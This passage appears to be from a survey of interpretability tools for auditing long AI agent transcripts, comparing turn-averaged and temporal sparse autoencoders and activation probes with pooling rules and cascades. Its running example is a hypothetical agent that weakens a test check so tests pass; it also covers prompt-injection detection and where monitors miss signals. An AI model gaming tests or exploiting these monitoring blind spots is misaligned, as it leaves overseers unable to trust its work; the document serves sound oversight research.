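The turn-averaged SAE recovers about 90% of the variation between turn means. On single tokens it does worse than if it had ignored its input. Losing the remainder cannot be the whole explanation, because even a copy of the exact turn mean at every token would have an error of at most 1. Single tokens must look so different from the averages in training that the wrong features fire. An auditor therefore can't run a turn-averaged SAE token by token to find out where in turn 212 something happened. (The 0.097 does not make it a more accurate SAE than the per-token one either, since the two figures are for different targets.)

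A mean can also be a poor substitute for per-token activations inside a running model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a simulated robot from images and instructions. The unmodified model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. In the part of the model that produces the movements, replacing the activations with per-token SAE reconstructions lowered success to 83.6%, and copying a reconstruction of the mean to every position lowered it to 8.9%. Late layers in the part that encodes the scene and the goal tolerated averaging much better, with 60% to 85% success. Activations in those layers hardly differ from one position to another, so the mean loses little information.

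### A wrong answer about the digit 9

In the most striking example from Der and colleagues, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The assistant answers 95. (The correct answer is 88.)

The strongest per-token features were about numbers, such as digit sums, place values and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had similar features, but it also had "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect numerical or factual answers". The nested SAE also had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles. An auditor reading the turn-averaged features would learn that the answer was probably wrong, as well as that the turn was about numbers, which is all the per-token features would show.

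We can be less sure that the puzzle feature detects errors. It was named from texts showing other failed puzzles, such as a reply that 99 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. If the chatbots in the training data nearly always failed these puzzles, a feature that responds to any puzzle about missing digits would have received the same name. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature turns off would help settle this. The evidence that the second feature detects errors is stronger, because it also fires on a different kind of mistake, a reply that the largest prime below 100 is 119.

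The same doubt would matter a great deal in the billing run. A feature called "weakening a test so that it passes" might activate on every test edit, including many legitimate ones.

### Identifying a turn and describing it

Der and colleagues also compared the SAEs on 2,000 turns kept out of training, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each turn had five lists of feature names. One came from the turn-averaged SAE, and the per-token and nested SAEs each produced two, one by summing token activations and one by taking their maximum. Claude wrote a summary of each turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone, intent and certainty, under instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text.

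There were four tests:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw one list of features and ten texts, and had to pick the text that the list belonged to.
- It saw a summary and two lists of equal length, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. With every pairing of the five lists, this came to 20,000 comparisons.
- It ranked all five lists against the summary at once.
- An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, measured how near the feature names came to each field of the summary. This test needed no judge.

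| Features | Right text among ten | Average win rate in pairs | Average rank (1 is best) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The weak nested lists inflate the win rates of the others. In the more informative direct comparison, turn-averaged features beat per-token features with maximum pooling 79.7% of the time.

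The two leading methods swap ranks between the tests because one test rewards features that identify a turn and the other rewards features that describe it. Maximum pooling ranks a feature highly if it fired strongly on even one token. If a reply mentions carbonara, a feature for pasta will distinguish it from nine random texts, though it doesn't describe the reply's tone or purpose. A feature such as "enthusiastic explanation of a technical topic" can describe a turn well, but it is poor at identifying that turn because it fits thousands of others.

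Turn-averaged features also owe some of their advantage in description to how Der and colleagues set up the tests. Most of the 24 fields concern properties such as structure, voice and audience, and the summaries leave out the original wording, so features that respond to particular words have little to match. The results show that averaging does what its inventors intended, but they don't show that turn-averaged features contain more information overall.

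Identifying a turn would probably be harder in an agent transcript than in this test. The nine wrong texts were random turns from other conversations, usually on a different topic. In the billing run, the turns on either side of turn 212 come from the same agent working on the same code, so their averages could well share most of their strongest features.

These figures are from the main text of the paper, and other versions differ slightly. In the June update by Der and colleagues, 77% of preferences favored turn-averaged features over per-token ones. The update also places the SAE at the model's middle layer, while the paper places it at layer 19, about 70% of the way through. The figure for the direct comparison is 79.7% in the paper's main text but 74.8% in its appendix.

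The choice of judge made a much larger difference. Der and colleagues tried "prefilling" the judge's reply, which means writing the start of it, a common way to get output in a fixed format. With a prefill, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged list in 50.6% of direct comparisons, no better than chance. Prefilling had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, raising its preference for the turn-averaged list from 67.8% to 84.4%. Der and colleagues conclude that prefilled Sonnet is not a reliable judge for this task. That is plausible, since the other three setups and the embedding test all favored turn-averaged features, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

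### Finding features for a kind of conduct

An auditor may know what conduct to look for without knowing which of 32,768 features correspond to it. Der and colleagues identify those features by giving the model contrasting instructions. For sycophancy, they told the model in one set of runs to flatter users and agree with them, and in another to be honest and direct. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were in the first set. For the billing run, an auditor could tell the model in one set to get the tests passing by any means, and in the other to fix the underlying bug.

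The results are useful but noisy. The ten highest-ranked turn-averaged features for sycophancy include ones for compliments and flattery, but the top one is about friendly farewells. For hallucination, the top feature is about *declining* to predict uncertain events, even though one set of instructions told the model to invent facts confidently. The per-token features also included relevant candidates, and Der and colleagues did not measure which kind did better. An auditor would have to check each candidate on real turns before relying on it.

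### Chunks, steps and windows

Activations can also be averaged over units other than a turn. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives each step of a model's reasoning its own set of features, and accounts for earlier steps so that the features capture what the new step adds. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) averages Qwen3.5-9B's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. Its Mean-Chunk SAE has the same loss as a turn-averaged SAE, so it is a fairly direct test of the idea by a different group.

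In a test by Wang's team, averaging roughly doubled the share of high-level features, from 17.2% in an ordinary SAE to 34.8% in Mean-Chunk, though most features still failed the test. The team drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a judge look at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain.

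Wang and colleagues also looked for backtracking, where a passage abandons one plan for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This matters for agents, which can drop an approach without announcing it. On the original wording, however, a token-level SAE had the best recall across the types of reasoning tested.

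Their main objection to Mean-Chunk, and by extension to turn-averaged SAEs, is that an average still contains traces of wording and formatting, and the loss rewards the SAE for reproducing them. They therefore also trained a Cross-Chunk SAE, which looks at one chunk $A$ and predicts the mean of a neighbouring chunk $B$ that the model has processed separately:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert \hat{y}(\bar{x}_A) - \bar{x}_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\bar{x}_B) - \bar{x}_A \rVert^2 \right).$$

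The subject of a passage often helps to predict the next one, but its exact wording helps little. In a test of matching passages from the same document that shared few words, Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five of 749 candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk's features might be useful for identifying the phases of an agent run. They seem a bad choice for finding an isolated act like the edit at turn 212, because the training does not reward the SAE for keeping information that neighbouring passages do not help to predict.

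The right window width depends on how much of the text the signal covers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), pairs of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs it from the description. Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so they gave it activations averaged over windows of different widths.

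In one test, Qwen3-8B had learned to keep a secret word, and the descriptions mentioned the word mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA revealed it less often as the window widened. For the other test, Bazzani and Mossing used clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken or information was missing, and kept only the cases where the model silently invented the missing value. The descriptions exposed the invention more often as the window widened up to the length of the invented passage, and less often beyond that. They caution that the results of this second test vary a lot between training runs, and use it only to study the effect of width.

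Averaging over turns is awkward because an agent's turn can be any length. If turn 212 consists of a short edit and a few sentences of justification, the average may capture the deception well, but if the agent rewrites a 3,000-token test file and changes one rounding check along the way, the average will mostly reflect an ordinary rewrite. Training can help. When Bazzani and Mossing included averages over 4 to 256 tokens in the NLA's training, the NLA recovered the secret word more often from wide windows. An auditor could also divide long turns into blocks, but would then have more features to look through.

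### From chat replies to agent runs

Der and colleagues tested turn-averaged SAEs on one 7-billion-parameter model and trained them on everyday chat. The average training turn was under 200 tokens, while turns in the billing run average 667. To see whether the method could handle longer spans, they averaged documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens into a single vector each. They chose two examples, one on investment and one on computer graphics, by hand from a pool of about fifty.

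Both examples look encouraging because the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for macroeconomics on the first document and one for computer graphics on the second, while the per-token SAE had neither. But the second document is a research paper about rendering grass, and one of the features listed as evidence for the turn-averaged SAE is "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations". That seems to be the closest topic that people ask chatbots about.

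Averaging a long document into one vector is also quite different from following a long run. The longest conversation that Der and colleagues analyzed turn by turn had 14 turns, and they used it to build an attribution graph with turns in place of tokens. By turn 500 of the billing run, the model has more than 300,000 tokens of earlier work in its context, and the same kind of message could produce different activations there than at the start of a chat.

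An SAE for auditing agents would probably need to be trained on tool results as well as the user's and assistant's turns. Much of an agent transcript consists of tool results, such as file listings, error messages and test output. SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times as large on the user's turns, and training on both removed most of the gap. Without tool results in its training data, an SAE's features for them may be only loosely related to the text.

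## The case for separating slow and fast signals at every token

An agent's turn ends when the agent stops writing or calls a tool, which may not coincide with any change inside the model. In the billing run, the instruction to make the tests pass matters for all 600 turns, the work on rounding for about 60, and a closing bracket for one token. Averaging over a turn suits signals that last about a turn, but it blurs shorter ones together and splits longer ones into pieces. Several groups therefore keep a description at every token and sort its contents by how long they last. In the most ambitious version, training determines each feature's duration separately.

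### Filtering activations by frequency

The idea comes from signal processing, and Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, applied it to language models before SAEs were in use there. They treated each entry of the activation vector as a signal that varies from token to token, much as a sound varies over time, and split it into waves of different lengths. If the entry has the values $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$ over $N$ tokens, the strength of wave $k$ is

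$$c_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)\,k\,\pi}{2N} .$$

Wave 0 is flat, so its strength is proportional to the signal's average over the text, which a turn-averaged SAE uses. Setting the strengths of the unwanted waves to zero and reversing the transformation leaves only the slow part of the signal, or only the fast part.

Tamkin and colleagues did this to BERT, a language model from 2018, with five frequency bands over 512 tokens. They then trained simple classifiers on each band. The slowest band was best for recognizing a document's topic, and much better than the unfiltered activations. A middle band was best for recognizing what an utterance was doing, such as apologizing or hedging. For parts of speech the fastest band did best, though the unfiltered activations did better still. (The wave lengths they list seem to be too short by a factor of four. By the formula, wave $k$ repeats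 every $2N/k$ tokens, so wave 8 takes 128 tokens, where they give 32.)

Removing the fast variation made topic easier to read. But the researchers had to choose the frequency bands, and they worked with single entries of the activation. The newer methods apply the same idea to features, which are easier to interpret.

### How long a feature's signal lasts

An ordinary SAE encodes each token without reference to the ones before it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of a feature's signal remains after the feature has fired. They took the projection $p_t = d_j \cdot x_t$ of each activation onto the direction of feature $j$ and computed

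$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t} \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]} .$$

A value of 1 means the whole rise is still there $\tau$ tokens later, and 0 means none of it is. In documents of up to 1,024 tokens, the value fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$. On that curve, about 14% of the signal present one token after firing is still there after 512 tokens. The signal lasts because the document stays on its subject. In control texts that Luo and colleagues stitched together from sentences of different documents, less than half a percent would be left after the same distance.

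Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found something similar for whole activations. Combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. By comparison, 500 random directions would account for about a fifth in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model whose activations have 2,304 entries. They also found that activations vary in more directions later in a text. An SAE that allows the same number of active features everywhere may therefore allow too few late in a long context, and give different features to nearly identical activations.

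### Splitting off what the context already contains

Lubana and colleagues use this overlap with the past to divide each activation in two. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}, \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\!\left(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\right),$$

where $D$ holds the dictionary's directions. A single attention layer builds the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ out of earlier activations. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever is left, with $\sigma$ keeping only the strongest entries. Both codes train together to minimize the error of their sum. "Predictable" is a slightly generous word here, because the attention layer uses the current activation to choose which earlier ones to draw on. The code re-describes the current token in terms of the past, and is not a forecast made before the token arrived.

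They trained it on a billion token activations from Gemma-2-2B reading the Pile, a large public text collection, and trained three ordinary SAEs on the same data. Its reconstruction error on web text was 0.139, the same as the best of the three. It did slightly better on stories and slightly worse on code.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the two codes capture slow and fast signals. They split the activations for short stories (up to 100 tokens) into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, then compared each part with each code on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

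| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In fifty synthetic stories, mostly under 150 tokens long and with abrupt changes of event, predictable codes were similar within each event and differed between events. In the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable code linked "man" to the boat, while the ordinary SAE codes followed the misleading reading of "the old man" as a noun phrase.

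This suggests a way to find where one phase of the billing run ends and the next begins without first writing the list of categories that Transect requires. But the longest text in these experiments was a 500-token random walk through a small grid of words, which is shorter than an average turn in the billing run.

The predictable code is also hard to read. It has no limit on the number of active entries, and Luo and colleagues counted about 3,700 per token on Gemma, against 20 for an ordinary SAE. An auditor could see that the code had changed but would struggle to see what it had changed to. In their tests, the method also explained only 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for an ordinary SAE. They trained it on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues, whose figures show no such gap, so it may have needed more training. The two codes also compete to explain the activation, and on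 Llama models the novel code at times suddenly became dominant. A different sparsity rule fixed this in the middle layers, but at a layer about 80% of the way through the model, the predictable code did not dominate as it had elsewhere.

### Making neighbouring tokens agree

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every feature sparse and require only some of them to change slowly. A Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its dictionary for high-level features, which must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The other 80% fill in what is missing. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ the cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. With $N$ texts in a batch, the training loss has an extra term,

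$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus a second copy with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those of other texts. Without the second requirement, the SAE could satisfy the first by leaving the same features on all the time.

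Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, again with text from the Pile. They compared them with an ordinary SAE and with a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two groups of features but no loss term for neighbouring tokens. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, within a percentage point of the other two SAEs. They measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. The Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding Matryoshka features.

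The features tracked changes of subject well. Bhalla and colleagues spliced together a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and different features activated on each passage. Some stayed active into the next, unrelated passage, possibly because the model still retained the earlier context.

In a more practical test, they averaged the features over chatbot answers that people had either preferred or rejected. Features for crime and violence marked the rejected answers, as expected, but so did features for legal language, quotations and transition phrases. These other features reflected length. Rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, because people often chose a short, useless reply over a long, harmful one. The Matryoshka SAE instead produced features such as bicycle components. A tool that finds patterns an auditor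 wasn't looking for could be useful, though this one still needed an average over each answer to find them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied Temporal SAEs to model reasoning, which also spans many tokens.

Two later results are less encouraging. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on Pythia, the high-level features were less smooth than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11, where lower is smoother). Bhalla and colleagues had reported the reverse (0.09 against 0.17). The two teams agree on Gemma. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar contrastive loss to video, where a feature for a hand pushing an object may fire in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later. The correlation between features in consecutive frames was 0.435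 before encoding and 0.277 after an ordinary SAE. The contrastive loss raised it to 0.299, recovering about a seventh of the drop.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

Temporal Feature Analysis and Temporal SAEs both fix in advance which part of the code handles slow signals. Luo and colleagues instead give every feature its own persistence value $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999 and let training set it. At token $t$, a Persistent SAE computes the feature's sparse activation $a_t$ in the usual way and mixes it into a running state $h_t$:

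$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_t .$$

The reconstruction sums the features' directions, as in an ordinary SAE, but weights each one by its state instead of its activation. Training raises a feature's $\lambda$ if carrying the feature's state forward helps reconstruct later tokens, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose a slow feature with $\lambda = 0.9$ and a fast one with $\lambda = 0.1$ both fire with strength 10 at tokens 1, 4 and 8, and both states start at zero. At token 1, the slow state becomes $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the fast state becomes $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Neither feature fires at token 2, so the slow state falls to $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the fast state to $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. The slow state falls again to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ at token 3, then rises to $0.9 \times 0.81 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.73$ at token 4.

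| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow state | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.73 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| Fast state | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The fast state is close to a copy of the activation. The slow state stays fairly low, but it builds up over the three firings and reflects how often the feature has fired recently.

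Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with about 500 million tokens of the Pile, in sequences of 256 tokens. For comparison, they trained ordinary, Matryoshka and Temporal SAEs on the same number of tokens. On Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as the best of the others. Most features were fast. Luo and colleagues call the most persistent 1% (164 of 16,384) "slow".

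These slow features mainly carry the subject of the text. The test joined exam questions on different subjects into one sequence and used a probe to identify the current subject at each token. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Persistent SAE's features are added to the probe from slowest to fastest, and the other methods' features are added in random order.

| Features on Gemma-2-2B | Using 1% of them | Using all of them |
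|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE with a running average ($\lambda = 0.9$) | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features do nearly as well as the whole dictionary, and finding them requires no subject labels. But the simpler alternative in the middle row, smoothing the output of an existing SAE, has the best score in the table. Luo and colleagues count smoothing as a failure because the resulting reconstruction explains only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder. An auditor who only wants to follow the subject of a run may not need good reconstruction, and could smooth the output of an SAE that someone has already trained and labelled.

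Slow features are harder to explain from examples. In the usual test, a language model is given an explanation based on a feature's strongest examples and has to predict where the feature fires. On Gemma, fast features scored 0.89 and slow ones 0.79. Fast features fire more often on nouns, or on fixed strings such as the start of a database command, so the passage around the token usually explains the firing. Slow features fire more on punctuation and conjunctions, which look much the same whatever the subject of the text. The test also scores the activation at a single token, while most of the information a slow feature carries is in its accumulated state. In one spliced text, the average similarity between slow features' activations was only 0.03 higher within a subject than across subjects. For their accumulated states, the difference was 0.57.

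"Slow" is relative, however. A state's half-life is $\ln(1/2)/\ln\lambda$ tokens. On Pythia-160M, 95% of features have a $\lambda$ below about 0.45, which gives a half-life of less than one token. Among the example Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list, the slowest is about cosmology and has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, or a half-life of eight tokens. Even a feature at the limit of 0.999 would lose about half its state over one average turn of the billing run. Training on longer sequences does not seem to help much, since going from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median $\lambda$ on Pythia-160M only from 0.122 to 0.151. Larger models have slower features, but the median $\lambda$ on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia is 0.338, which still gives a half-life well under one token.

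This makes the experiment most relevant to auditors a little puzzling. Luo and colleagues used records of an agent that had encountered a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something it read, such as an email. They kept only failed attacks, so that no obviously malicious action would reveal the injection. They then ran each record through Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe to recognize an injection from the model's features at the end of the suspicious passage. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal there. Over the next 350 tokens their signal fell towards chance, while the signal from the slow features stayed clearer.

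A memory of eight tokens can't carry a signal across 350 tokens. Unless a few features have a far higher $\lambda$ than the published examples, most of the signal must come from slow features firing again because Gemma's activations still contain information about the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest this as one of two sources, alongside the carried state. If it is the main one, the Persistent SAE has found features that the model keeps reusing, which is valuable, but the SAE's memory contributes little at that distance.

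They also pushed Gemma's activations along the slow features' combined direction. This made Gemma more inclined to answer that there had been an injection, at every distance they tried, which shows that the features influence the model reading the record. The agent was a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent itself still represented.

### Smooth features and abstract features

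All three methods rest on the assumption that meaning changes slowly and wording changes fast. Der and colleagues object that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions across a context instead of staying on. If so, a loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens penalises some of the features an auditor most wants. For example, a model might represent the weakened rounding check as cheating for a few tokens at turn 212, again when it describes the change, and once more in its final message, even though cheating is an abstract concept. Conversely, a feature for indented code could stay on for thousands of tokens without indicating what the agent is trying to do.

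An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues gives the objection some support. They changed the loss so that each token had to agree with a random one from the preceding 25 tokens or so, instead of its immediate neighbour. On Pythia, this made the features better for identifying a passage but not for identifying its meaning. Accuracy rose by 11 points for identifying which exam question a token came from, but fell by 2 points for identifying the question's subject.

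Persistent SAEs partly answer this objection, because their loss has no term that rewards smooth firing. Their slow features fire more erratically than the features of ordinary SAEs, with a smoothness score of 0.26 on Gemma against 0.14 (lower is smoother). Only their states are smooth (0.03), partly by construction, since the update multiplies each new activation by $1 - \lambda$. So a concept can fire at scattered positions and still leave a steady trace, provided the positions are close together. With a half-life of eight tokens, the trace of the edit at turn 212 would be gone long before the agent's final message, about 259,000 tokens later.

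The objection seems largely right for Temporal SAEs. They can find slow concepts, but an auditor should not treat the high-level group as a complete list of abstract concepts.

### What remains to be read

None of these methods shortens the output, which still grows with every token, and two of them make it longer. The table uses the counts that Luo and colleagues report for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Active entries per token | Over the billing run |
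|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 20 | 8 million |
| Persistent SAE (state) | 560 | 224 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis (both codes) | 3,680 | 1.5 billion |

Most of the entries in a Persistent SAE's state are small leftovers, and the 20 largest at each token reconstruct the activation almost as well as all of them. Keeping only those 20 still leaves 8 million entries over the whole run, compared with 76,800 for a turn-averaged SAE.

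Separating slow and fast signals gives an auditor a way to sort the entries. The auditor could plot each of the 164 slow features as a line, and a sudden change in many lines at once would suggest a new phase. Bhalla and colleagues propose using their features to track a model's state in this way. Reading the slow features once per turn would give 98,400 values, about as many as a turn-averaged SAE. But a state with a half-life of eight tokens mostly reflects the last thirty or so tokens of the turn, so the auditor would have to average over the turn or take many more readings.

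The fast features are no easier to review than before. If the edit at turn 212 changed a single line of a test, the fast features probably contain the clearest trace of it.

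## The case for keeping token detail and searching for the parts that matter

Suppose the edit at turn 212 takes up 40 tokens, one ten-thousandth of the billing run. Any average or summary that covers much more than those tokens will mostly describe something else. The fourth approach therefore leaves every token's activation as it is and gives each one a quick score, so the auditor can spend their time on the few places that score high.

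The scoring takes very little compute because the model has already produced the activations. A linear probe multiplies each of the 3,584 entries of an activation in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by a weight and adds up the results. Over 400,000 tokens, that is about 1.4 billion multiplications, while the model needs roughly seven billion to process a single token. An auditor could run a hundred probes over the whole run, each for a different kind of misconduct, using about as much compute as the model needs to process twenty tokens. Deciding what to do with the 400,000 scores from each probe is harder.

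### From token scores to one score

An auditor wants one number per text to decide whether it needs attention, but a good probe can fail completely on long texts if it uses the wrong pooling rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several pooling rules for recognizing users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, using prompts of up to about a million tokens.

The simplest rule is the mean, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $T$ the number of tokens:

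$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot x_t .$$

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It passes each activation through a small network to get $y_t$. Each of its $H$ heads then has a query vector $q_h$, which sets a token's weight, and a value vector $v_h$, which sets its score:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_t e^{\,q_h\cdot y_t}\,(v_h\cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{\,q_h\cdot y_t}} .$$

MultiMax drops the weights, and each head simply keeps its highest-scoring token:

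$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_t\,(v_h\cdot y_t) .$$

The "max of rolling means" is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one. For a single head, this is

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\,q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\,q\cdot y_j}} .$$

The attention probe weights tokens using softmax, which works well on short prompts and badly on long ones. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request has a total weight of about 2,970 and everything else has 980, so the request determines 75% of the score. In a 400,000-token prompt, the same request determines less than 1%.

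The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, as one would expect if the signal is diluted. These results contradict the paper's statement that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering" on long contexts. The table compares the main pooling rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompt as text.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
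|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Using the maximum token score makes a probe overtrigger, because adding harmless tokens to a text can never lower its highest score and will sometimes raise it. This is probably why the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most of the harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum makes it harder for one odd token to get a text flagged.

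AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best one also relies on extreme scores, both the highest and the lowest. This probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it performed almost as well as the attention probe trained on long ones, which cost 22 times as much to train. So a better pooling rule can provide most of the benefit of long training data, at least for this task.

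(The weighted errors need some care. The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The printed errors come out only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, AlphaEvolve's design would score about 4.2% and the probe trained on long prompts about 3.9%, so their order would stay the same.)

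The long prompts were also easier in one respect than an agent transcript. The researchers made them by placing a complete harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code that didn't contribute to the harm. On conversations where the malicious purpose emerged over several turns, the rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks, AlphaEvolve's probe missed 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Those conversations are closer to an agent run, where an action may look wrong only to a reader who remembers a much earlier instruction.

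### Passing the doubtful cases to a language model

A probe does not have to decide every case. In a cascade, it settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model, which reads the text. With a probe score $f(S)$ for text $S$ and two thresholds, the rule is

$$\text{decision}(S)=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } f(S)\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<f(S)<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(S)\ge\tau_2 .\end{cases}$$

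To find good thresholds, the Google DeepMind team started by sending every prompt to the language model. They then moved prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that added less error. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. It sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, though an appendix gives about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some that Flash got wrong. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

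In 2025, Anthropic similarly found that its linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and that they worked well as the first stage of a cascade. By January 2026, both companies were using probe-first cascades in their products, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

An auditor could use the same idea on a finished run by passing the highest-scoring turns to a stronger reader. The top 8% of the billing run would be 48 turns, or about 32,000 tokens. A person could read those in an hour and a half, compared with twenty hours for the whole run. A natural language autoencoder could describe just the highest-scoring tokens. But nobody will see the edit at turn 212 if it isn't among those 48 turns.

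Google's results also cover only user requests. The researchers left monitoring of model outputs and of runs still in progress to future work. The user's request in the billing run was innocent, so a probe for harmful requests would have had nothing to detect.

### Probes on agent transcripts

Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested probes on records of agents using tools. They built their probe for the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. A language model divided each transcript into chunks of one request, action or explanation each. It then labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless under a fixed policy, or left it unlabeled if its answers to the policy questions did not determine a label.

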